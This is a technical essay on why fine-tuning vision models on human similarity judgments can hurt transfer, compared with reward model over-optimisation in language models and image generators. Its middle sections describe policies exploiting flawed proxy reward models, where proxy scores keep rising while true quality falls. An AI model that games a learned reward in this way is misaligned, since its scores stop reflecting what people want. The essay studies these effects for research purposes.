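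Suppose three models choose the same image as people on 60%, 70% and 80% of triplets, and score 50, 60 and 70 on some other task. Alignment with people and score on the other task are perfectly correlated. Fine-tuning all three models on human judgments then raises each one's alignment by 10 points and lowers its score on the other task by 5. The correlation is still perfect, although every model is now worse at the other task.

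This can happen because models differ in many ways besides alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training a network to imitate another, or pretraining it on a larger version of ImageNet, tended to raise both its alignment and its few-shot accuracy. Either could make alignment correlate with few-shot accuracy even if alignment itself had no effect on transfer. They statistically corrected for ImageNet accuracy, but that doesn't remove every such difference. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS raises alignment without changing the architecture or the original pretraining data, so it may bring none of the benefits that usually come with high alignment.

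The same caution applies to studies that seem to show the opposite of the NIGHTS result.

### When better source training transfers better

The best-known evidence that better source models transfer better comes from *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018). They trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet with matched settings and tested them on 12 other classification datasets. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. Its correlation with average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 when the whole network was fine-tuned.

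This compares fully trained architectures, so it doesn't conflict with a decline late in a single run. A better architecture can have better features than a weaker one at every stage of training, even if its own features get worse late in training.

The result for frozen features also depended on the matched settings. With publicly available versions of the networks, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the low correlation to four training choices, among them dropout and label smoothing, two common forms of regularisation. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed transfer by about as much as the difference between the worst and best networks. Networks with similar accuracy on the source task can therefore have very different features, and the same might be true of networks with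 similar accuracy on held-out NIGHTS triplets. The training choices mattered much less when the whole network was trained on the new task.

More recent work emphasises how well the source task matches the target. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two models, both pretrained on prostate scans, on five medical imaging tasks in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*. One had learned to fill in missing parts of scans, and the other to tell scan regions apart. Each gained most on tasks that resembled its pretraining. For example, the first did 20.72% better than a specialised model at correcting distorted scans, but its pretraining made almost no difference to grading suspected cancers (0.634, against 0.620 when trained from scratch).

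The size of the effect is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report the same gains for both models, 21.23% on grading and 8.99% on outlining lesions, but describe them as limited for one model and the largest for the other, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. They also measured the match by how little the features changed during training on the target, which makes the match hard to use for prediction. Still, the idea fits the results on NIGHTS, where the judgments involve layout and number and the gains include counting and position.

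Stronger counter-evidence comes from studies that, like the one on NIGHTS, compare checkpoints from the same run. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), later checkpoints were generally better starting points for further training. Accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving up to checkpoint 60, while accuracy on simple drawings levelled off at about checkpoint 10. Deng and colleagues found that their own rule did not hold for MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method whose frozen features kept improving with longer pretraining. They suggest that training without category labels ties the features less closely to the source dataset. If so, the decline depends on the training signal as well as the length of training.

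An older study, *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014), found that stopping early didn't improve transfer in its main experiment. Performance on every target task levelled off by 200,000 updates and did not fall. But the source training showed little overfitting, and early stopping did help in cases where there was more, such as a network fine-tuned on photographs of landmarks to make it better at finding other pictures of the same thing. The clothing test is quite similar, because it also fine-tunes a trained network on a narrower set of images and then uses it for retrieval. Ordinary overfitting may therefore explain the decline on DeepFashion2, even though most of the other experiments here look more like over-specialisation.

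## How far does the parallel with over-optimised reward models hold?

The curves have a similar shape, but probably different causes. When developers train a language model or an image generator to score well on a learned measure of human preference, real quality often rises and then falls. Clothing retrieval followed a similar pattern when Sundaram and colleagues trained for longer on NIGHTS. But a language model or image generator produces new outputs that the learned measure can misjudge, while perceptual fine-tuning doesn't generate outputs to be scored. The "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities after training on human preferences, is a closer match.

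### Reward models and policies

A reward model is a network that gives an output a single number, meant to predict how much people would like it. To train one, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They usually assume that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

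If the first of two options has a reward 0, 1 or 3 points higher than the second, the predicted probability that a person chooses it is 50%, 73% or 95%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the choices people made. Like the hinge loss on NIGHTS, this objective constrains only differences, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss.

The policy is the model that generates the answers or images. Developers can use a reward model to improve it in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n outputs and the developers keep the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs, an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats.

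The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over outputs from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one is now than it was originally. If every output the new policy produces is ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

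### An experiment with a "gold" reward model

Tracking real quality during this kind of optimisation would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers written by a language model, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for validation.

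They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels. These had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold score R well. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is

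R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how much the policy gains from moving away from its starting point, and β sets how quickly those gains erode. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. They expect the second formula to fail very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

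With illustrative constants α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope of the second formula's curve is 0.5 − 0.5 log d. This is zero when log d = 1, so the curve peaks at d = e, or about 2.72.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Nearly three-quarters of the best possible gain comes by d = 1. The position of the peak is sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak out to d = 4.48 and raises its height to 1.79. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold score began to fall. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, though Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

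They distinguish two main ways a proxy can mislead. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score on average, because high proxy scores are partly due to luck. Noise makes the gains smaller than they look, but it can't turn them into losses.

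The second is a change in the kind of answer the proxy has to score, which Gao and colleagues think causes most of the decline. As the policy changes, more of its answers fall outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops improving them.

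One of their sample questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34.

Scores for a single question fluctuate, and the best of 30,000 answers was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The correct answer's gold score was lower, so the gold model is also flawed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

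### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, these methods calculate

x = b[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to an answer. The constant b controls how far the model can move, with smaller values allowing larger changes. DPO uses a logistic loss on x. Another method, IPO, uses (x − 1)², and a third, SLiC, uses max(0, 1 − x), which is the same kind of hinge loss as in perceptual fine-tuning.

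In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of b for each combination of method and size. GPT-4 then judged how often a model's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

The share of wins rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which suggests that a hinge loss protects no better against this decline than DPO's loss, even though its gradient is zero once a pair reaches the margin.

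The decline often began within the first epoch. Runs with loose limits on how far the model could move from its starting point did best after about a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. Rafailov and colleagues saved only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the timing of the peak is approximate. The peak still came well before the models had seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline.

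Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results when the share of wins replaced the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results aren't evidence for the logarithmic form in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause differs from the one in reinforcement learning, since there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They argue that the preference pairs constrain the model too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the original model assigns equal probability. One person prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the reverse. The loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers have equal probability, whether the model gives each of them 50% or gives each almost none and puts nearly all its probability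 on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

The NIGHTS triplets also leave much of the feature space undetermined, so they too allow solutions that are worse for other tasks.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, a model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer was almost no guide to the quality of its summaries. Alignment with human judgments on NIGHTS could be just as poor a guide to retrieval performance.

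### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons should make a reward model more reliable and allow more optimisation before quality falls. In a study last revised in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. They model the problem as choosing good responses from a large pool whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. The average gain over the original policy can't exceed

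σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, for example, the logarithm is 7.6, so the limit stops rising once K reaches that value, at a gain of 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the highest possible gain by only 14%, to about 4.5σ.

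In the formula, the gain levels off but does not decline. To prove that this gain is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that is the best estimate the comparisons allow, and optimising harder against such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. Quality can therefore fall only if the proxy makes worse use of its data, as trained networks presumably do.

To test the prediction about data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold reward each proxy could achieve when selecting from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The advantage over the log M curve was not statistically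 significant for this proxy, but it was for the two larger ones when the labels had no noise.

The 97% to 99% quality of fit reported in the abstract covers only the noise-free labels. With noisy labels, it was about 95% to 96%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

### Image generators trained on preference scores

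Image generators offer a case closer to vision research. Their reward models take an image and its prompt and return a score. *ReNO* (2024) describes several of them. HPSv2 and PickScore are both large CLIP-type networks fine-tuned on human choices between images, with more than 500,000 choices used for PickScore. ImageReward adds a small network to the features of BLIP, another model that relates images to text.

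The human data behind HPSv2 and PickScore are much less clean than the unanimous votes in NIGHTS. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that a single annotator judged each pair for HPSv2. It also warns that a generator trained on PickScore's scores may become more likely to produce explicit images, even for harmless prompts, because PickScore's data came from a public web application and included many prompts for explicit content.

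In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four reward models, including ImageReward and PickScore. Too much optimisation made the images look worse and match their prompts less well. The problem was most severe with reward models whose scores agreed poorly with human judgments.

They measured this agreement on 27,500 images, with three people judging whether each one matched its prompt. PickScore and ImageReward usually did better than networks that hadn't trained on human preferences, but they still made basic mistakes. For the prompt "a book and a teddy bear", all four reward models scored an image that people had marked as wrong above one they had marked as right. ImageReward found prompts that asked for a certain number of objects especially hard. Given one correct and one incorrect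 image for such a prompt, it would score the correct one higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 73% for PickScore and 50% for guessing.

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that some over-optimised image generators produce excessive detail and fine-grained noise, while others make nearly identical images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls the loss of recognisable content "semantic collapse" and the loss of variety "diversity collapse". It measures variety with LPIPS and DreamSim, so these two similarity measures, which were trained on human judgments, help to detect over-optimisation.

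Methods that reach the same high score can do different amounts of damage. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared generators that had all reached a score of about 7 on a learned measure of attractiveness. Some gave their images much the same style, background and sunlight, while others kept more variety and followed the prompts better. Similarly, the maps that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to THINGS judgments had nearly equal human alignment but differed greatly in transfer.

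More recent reward models can still be over-optimised. *DiT-Reward* (2026) used a new reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by reinforcement learning, and the generator's score rose steadily from −0.94 to 5.06. But visible faults appeared at around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images matched their prompts less closely. The same thing happened at a similar stage with an older reward model, HPSv3.

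The resemblance to the turning point on NIGHTS is a coincidence, since the two experiments differ in their models, data and training methods.

The decline isn't inevitable within a given training run. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a generator's average PickScore rose from 20.87 to 23.00 without a training penalty for moving away from the original model, and the other quality measures showed no clear sign of harm. Several of these measures, such as ImageReward and HPSv3, also come from human preference data, so they may miss some of the same flaws as PickScore, and human ratings would be stronger evidence.

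### KL penalties and reward ensembles

The standard precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, so that moving further away pays off only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping early. The penalty made the policy converge sooner but didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

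Image generators start with noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. *ImageReFL* (2025) describes a more selective approach that uses the original model for the early steps and the fine-tuned one for the rest. This preserves more variety and reduces visual faults.

Another remedy is to combine several reward models. Kim and colleagues average the scores and can also subtract a penalty for disagreement:

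combined reward = mean − λ × variance

If two models score an image 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so with λ = 1 the combined reward is 0.66. Two scores of 0.7 would give 0.7. An image therefore gains less from a high score that only one model gives.

Before combining the scores, Kim and colleagues adjusted each one by comparing the real prompt with similar but wrong ones. An image for "two dogs" gets a high adjusted score only if it fits that prompt clearly better than "three dogs". They measured agreement with people as the probability that a correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one. The adjustment raised this from 0.764 to 0.780 for PickScore, and adding the ensemble raised it to 0.822. Human evaluators judging how well images matched their prompts preferred generators trained on the combined reward twice as often as those trained on the ordinary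 rewards.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score if α and β stayed constant. With the illustrative constants, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short.

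### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with perceptual fine-tuning.

| Case | What training optimises | True aim | Distance from the start | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a reward model (Gao and colleagues) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL divergence | Gold reward |
| Language model trained directly on preference pairs (Rafailov and colleagues) | Fit to the pairs | Better summaries, with GPT-4 as judge | KL divergence | Share of wins |
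| Image generator with a reward model (Kim and colleagues, *DiT-Reward*) | Preference score | Images that people like and that match the prompt | Training steps, or KL divergence where the method penalises it | Match to the prompt, realism, variety |
| Vision backbone tuned on NIGHTS (Sundaram and colleagues) | Agreement with similarity judgments | Useful features for other tasks | Training steps only | Clothing retrieval, from its peak; classification of natural photographs, to below its starting level |

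All four cases rely on a limited set of comparisons and show an early gain followed by a decline in at least some runs. Staying near the starting point reduces the harm in all of them, but this is weak evidence of a common cause, because stopping sooner would avoid the decline whatever caused it.

Clean labels don't prevent the decline in either setting. The gold model's labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments were always consistent, and NIGHTS contains only unanimous votes. In both settings, the decline can come from cases the labels don't cover.

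The main difference is that reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs for the reward model to score. A small error in the reward model can then grow, because the policy produces more of whatever scores too high. Perceptual fine-tuning uses the same images throughout, with human answers fixed in advance, so the backbone can't produce an image that earns an undeserved score. Training directly on preference pairs also uses fixed data, so the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues are a better comparison than those by Gao and colleagues.

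The training data also relate differently to the true aim. A proxy reward model learns from gold labels to predict the gold score, so with enough data and a large enough network it should get closer to that score. NIGHTS judgments are about similarity, so a backbone could predict every possible one correctly and still be unable to tell two species of flower apart.

In their introduction, Sundaram and colleagues compare their approach to preference training for language models. They chose similarity judgments because these are a more stable and widely shared measure of perception than other preferences. This is a good reason to trust the labels, but they don't measure transfer.

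### Does a reward model overfit its own comparisons?

Perceptual fine-tuning is more like training the reward model than training the policy, because it adapts a pretrained network to a fixed set of human comparisons. If reward models overfit their comparisons after about one epoch, overfitting might also explain why retrieval on NIGHTS began to decline after about 1.15 epochs.

In one small test of this, Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for one epoch or four, and on 8,000 comparisons for one epoch. The table shows the loss on held-out comparisons. Lower is better, and guessing would give 0.693.

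| Training comparisons | Epochs | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

Training repeatedly on the same comparisons barely changed the loss and did not change the gold score after optimisation, while new comparisons helped a lot. So there was no sign of overfitting after the first epoch. But the models that saw only 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, so they had learned little that further training could make worse. The result may not hold for a network that already predicts human choices well before fine-tuning, as backbones do on NIGHTS.

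Evidence from NIGHTS also counts against overfitting after one epoch. Fu and colleagues used validation results to decide to train the combined DreamSim model for more than 5,000 steps. If accuracy on unseen judgments had started to fall at about 1,000 steps, they would have had reason to stop much sooner. DreamSim combines three backbones, and a single backbone might behave differently. Still, their result makes it less likely that the retrieval decline began because the model was getting worse at predicting human judgments.

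### Is it an alignment tax?

In work on language models, "alignment tax" describes a model that gets better at producing what people prefer but worse at something else, such as answering factual questions. This is the language-model counterpart of over-specialisation, because the preference training never included the lost ability.

The image reward model HPSv3 is a close parallel. Like a NIGHTS-tuned backbone, it is a pretrained network fine-tuned on people's choices between images, though for HPSv3 people chose the image they liked better. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested HPSv3 on visual understanding and found it much worse than the vision-language model it was built from. Both networks lost visual abilities that the new training didn't test.

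HPSv3 still predicted preferences well enough to guide a generator after losing some of its general understanding. In the experiments with *DiT-Reward*, generators trained with HPSv3 were modestly better at following prompts, particularly later in training.

Of the three comparisons, the alignment tax fits perceptual fine-tuning best. It describes the losses on natural photographs without requiring errors in a reward model or falling accuracy on unseen judgments. It doesn't explain why clothing retrieval improved at first. For retrieval to improve, training on the judgments must also have strengthened features that help to match garments. Retrieval would then peak when further gains in those features no longer made up for the loss of other detail.

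Over-optimisation is still a fair description when developers train a backbone for general use and pick the checkpoint with the best score on NIGHTS validation triplets, because they are using that score as a proxy for transfer.

No one seems to have fitted a formula like those of Gao and colleagues to the perceptual curve. Their formulas use KL divergence, which compares probabilities of outputs, but a backbone produces feature vectors without assigning them probabilities. The first step would be to choose another measure of distance, such as the average change in cosine distances between pairs of images in a fixed set.

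The number of steps might be an adequate substitute for the distance d if d grew steadily during training. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grows roughly linearly. This may not hold on NIGHTS, where more and more triplets stop contributing to the loss as training continues.

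Even a good fit would reveal little about the cause. The same formula described both reinforcement learning and direct training on preference pairs, though Rafailov and colleagues think the two over-optimise for different reasons. For direct training, a simple quadratic fit about as well.

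## How can one keep the gains without losing general features?

The easiest safeguard is to save the model often during training and choose a checkpoint based on its performance on other tasks as well as on human judgments. The best evidence for a more ambitious remedy comes from AligNet, a method that trains on millions of machine-labelled triplets and penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained weights. AligNet models matched human judgments more closely and usually improved on other tasks too, though most of their gain in few-shot classification came from copying a stronger model. Other remedies, such as averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, are easy to try on NIGHTS, but neither Sundaram and colleagues nor the AligNet team reported testing them.

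### Choosing a checkpoint

The evidence for stopping early on NIGHTS comes from the step experiment, which covers only clothing retrieval. Saving the model every 100 steps for two epochs gives 17 checkpoints, enough to locate a peak near step 1,000. With LoRA, each checkpoint takes only about 2.3 megabytes (0.67% of 86 million weights).

Each checkpoint then needs a score on unseen judgments and on a few transfer tasks. The set of tasks should include at least one that fine-tuning on NIGHTS usually improves and one that it usually harms, and it should use both nearest-neighbour search and a linear classifier. The numbers in this example are invented.

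| Step | Unseen NIGHTS judgments | Garment retrieval | Flower classification | Average change on the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 96.5% | 0 |
| 300 | 92.6% | 10.8% | 96.2% | +1.25 |
| 600 | 93.7% | 11.9% | 95.8% | +1.60 |
| 1,000 | 94.3% | 12.2% | 95.0% | +1.35 |
| 1,700 | 94.7% | 11.8% | 94.1% | +0.70 |

Step 600 has the best average, although agreement with human judgments is highest at step 1,700 and retrieval is best at step 1,000. Choosing step 600 lowers agreement by one point compared with step 1,700, but the error rate on flower classification rises from 3.5% to only 4.2%, rather than 5.9%.

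Researchers should fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before looking at the scores, because different rules favour different checkpoints. One option is to exclude any checkpoint that loses more than one point on any transfer task, then take the remaining one that agrees best with people. In the example, this rule also gives step 600.

Researchers must not choose the checkpoint using the same test scores they report. Suppose all 17 checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, roughly the sampling error on DeepFashion2. The highest-scoring checkpoint would then look about half a point better than it was. Real checkpoints share a training run and test images, so the bias would probably be smaller, but it would still make the chosen model look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set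 of garments and reporting results on another. Leaving at least one whole task out of the selection also tests whether the chosen checkpoint does well on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Early stopping can only select a checkpoint from the training run. If flower classification accuracy starts to fall in the first 100 steps, no checkpoint will have both the full gain in retrieval and the original accuracy on flowers.

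### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, train their final models on human judgments only indirectly. They fit a large "teacher" model to the judgments in THINGS, use it to label new triplets, and train other "student" backbones on those labels. Muttenthaler also led the gLocal study.

The teacher is the image encoder of SigLIP-So400m, an image-text model trained much like CLIP. The team froze it and learned a linear map for its features. They kept gLocal's penalty that pulls the mapped features towards a rescaled copy of the originals, but dropped its separate term for each image's neighbourhood. The map raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%. The ceiling is about 66.67% because people often disagree with each other.

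Most THINGS triplets have only one recorded answer, which doesn't show how sure people were. To estimate their certainty, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a statistical model that infers a range of plausible positions for each object from all the judgments together. They drew 50 samples from those ranges and averaged the predicted probabilities for each triplet. They then trained the teacher's map to match these averages.

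Such graded targets, or soft targets, also limit how far training pushes the features. With a single correct answer, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that answer approaches 1, so the gap between similarities can grow without limit. If the target is instead 60%, 30% and 10% for the three pairs, the loss is lowest when the first similarity exceeds the second by log 2, or 0.69, and the second exceeds the third by log 3, or 1.10. Larger gaps increase the loss, so human uncertainty acts as a regulariser.

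NIGHTS can't provide such targets, because Fu and colleagues kept only unanimous votes. Response times might help in future datasets. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that people took longer on triplets they disagreed about more. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.44, so timing is only a rough measure of uncertainty.

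To make the new triplets, the team ran the teacher on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar images. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the student gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃. Training minimises

average of Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

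The first part is the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is zero when they agree exactly. In the second part, θ is the student's current weights, θ₀ is its pretrained weights, and λ is the penalty's strength. For example, if two weights have moved by 0.1 and 0.2, they add 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the squared distance.

### What AligNet improved and what it made worse

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet improved classification from one labelled example per class in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on Pets rose 2.7-fold. Its accuracy on Pets fell after fine-tuning on NIGHTS, but that test used a linear classifier with far more labelled images, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

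The gains held when test images differed from the training images. All the models improved on the four BREEDS benchmarks, where a classifier might, for example, learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. They also all improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

The preprint's supplement shows some losses. SigLIP students got slightly worse on ImageNet-C, which has blurred and noisy images, and on ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, AligNet made little difference or lowered scores on these and similar tests. On the BAPPS distortions, DINOv1's agreement with people fell by less than a point in each category.

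Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe AligNet's robustness as comparable to that from adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately misleading changes to an image. Their comparison table isn't good evidence for this. It lists ImageNet-C scores of 34.3 for an ordinary ViT-B/16 from an earlier survey and 72.3 for their own ViT-B/16 after AligNet. But they report that AligNet raised ImageNet-C accuracy by only 1.8 points on average, so most of the difference must come from differences in the original models or the scoring.

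The AligNet paper reports no tests of counting, depth estimation or segmentation, where NIGHTS brought many of its gains. AligNet moves images of the same kind of object closer together, which should help with recognising categories but might make pose or the number of objects harder to read from the features. It shows that training on human similarity judgments can preserve or improve classification, but not whether the same model can also have the gains from NIGHTS.

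### Which parts of AligNet matter

The most informative ablation used the same teacher without the human-aligned map, so the students learned from SigLIP's original similarities. The table shows agreement with people on THINGS, where chance is 33.3%. For the "linear map only" column, the team froze the student and fitted a map to THINGS, as they had for the teacher.

| Student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Linear map only | AligNet |
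|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels | 34.92% | 47.47% | 45.47% | 60.45% |
| DINOv1 | 46.75% | 47.91% | 56.80% | 60.56% |
| DINOv2 | 51.24% | 49.49% | 60.51% | 62.13% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20% | 46.44% | 61.53% | 62.54% |

The human judgments clearly matter for agreement with people, but they matter much less for one-shot classification, where Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the teacher and the distillation method. AligNet still beat the unaligned version in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. Comparing only the original and final models would have made the human judgments seem responsible for far more of the gain.

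For BREEDS, they argue that the human data play a larger part, because some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four benchmarks. This is only suggestive, since a student's own pretraining could also explain the result. The direct test would be to run the unaligned version on BREEDS, which they don't report.

Students also did consistently and substantially worse when all three images in a triplet were drawn at random from ImageNet than when the triplets were built from clusters. Random triplets usually contain three unrelated things, while clustered triplets always require the model to keep two related images together and a third apart. Using ImageNet's category labels instead of clusters worked equally well. NIGHTS triplets contain no such comparisons between categories.

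Larger models gained more. With ten examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the small transformer, 6.3 for the base version and 8.3 for the large one.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on THINGS, trying different learning rates and other settings. In almost every case, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the original model. The fine-tuned models also agreed less with people on THINGS than AligNet models did. The researchers attribute this lower agreement to overfitting, which persisted even with strong regularisation. THINGS has 4.7 million judgments, over 300 times as many as the NIGHTS training set, so a large number of human judgments doesn't by itself preserve general features.

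The random triplets and single correct answers in THINGS are more likely to cause the problem than its small size (1,854 images), as the AligNet team suggests. AligNet kept most of its benefit for few-shot classification even when the team cut the number of images by up to a hundredfold, to about 13,000, or the number of triplets to about 100,000.

The ablations don't include a version without the weight penalty, and the team doesn't give the value of λ, so we can't tell how much of AligNet's success depends on staying close to the pretrained weights. The soft targets or the choice of triplets might have protected the features without the penalty.

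### Why 1,000 steps isn't a general limit

AligNet probably trained for far more than 1,000 steps without losing its overall gains. The team doesn't say how long fine-tuning lasted, but a single pass through ten million triplets in 1,000 steps would need batches of 10,000. With the batches of 16 that Sundaram and colleagues used, one pass would take 625,000 steps.

The only run with a stated length started from random weights. It lasted a million steps with 1,024 triplets in each batch, or about 100 passes through the data at about 9,800 steps per pass. This model had no pretrained features to lose, so the length of its training is little help in judging how long fine-tuning can safely last. It reached about 27% one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size, so the students still depended heavily on what they had learned in pretraining.

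When Muttenthaler and colleagues increased the number of triplets over four orders of magnitude, one-shot accuracy rose and then levelled off, with no reported decline. But using more triplets doesn't necessarily mean training for more steps, and the team compared finished models, so an earlier checkpoint might still have done better on some tasks.

These results are evidence against a fixed limit on training steps, but they don't show that training on NIGHTS could safely run longer. The safe length depends on what the training examples cover and on what keeps the weights near their pretrained values. AligNet uses a penalty to do this throughout training, but the recipe that Sundaram and colleagues describe has none.

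### Limiting which weights can change

LoRA's rank limits the number of directions in which a layer's output can change, but not how large those changes can be. A rank-16 correction to a layer with 768 outputs leaves at least 752 directions unchanged. It could still erase the information in the other 16, and that loss would affect later layers. Lowering the rank therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep a particular ability.

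With Adam, each update typically changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, so 1,000 steps at 0.0003 can move it by about 0.3 if every update goes in the same direction. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to move the weight equally far. A lower rate might therefore delay the decline without changing how good the features are at their best. Researchers can test this by comparing models trained at different rates that agree equally well with people, regardless of how many steps each one took.

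When used with LoRA, weight decay pulls a layer back towards its pretrained state. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls trainable weights towards zero, and because LoRA freezes the original weights, only the correction shrinks. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same penalty would pull the pretrained weights themselves towards zero.

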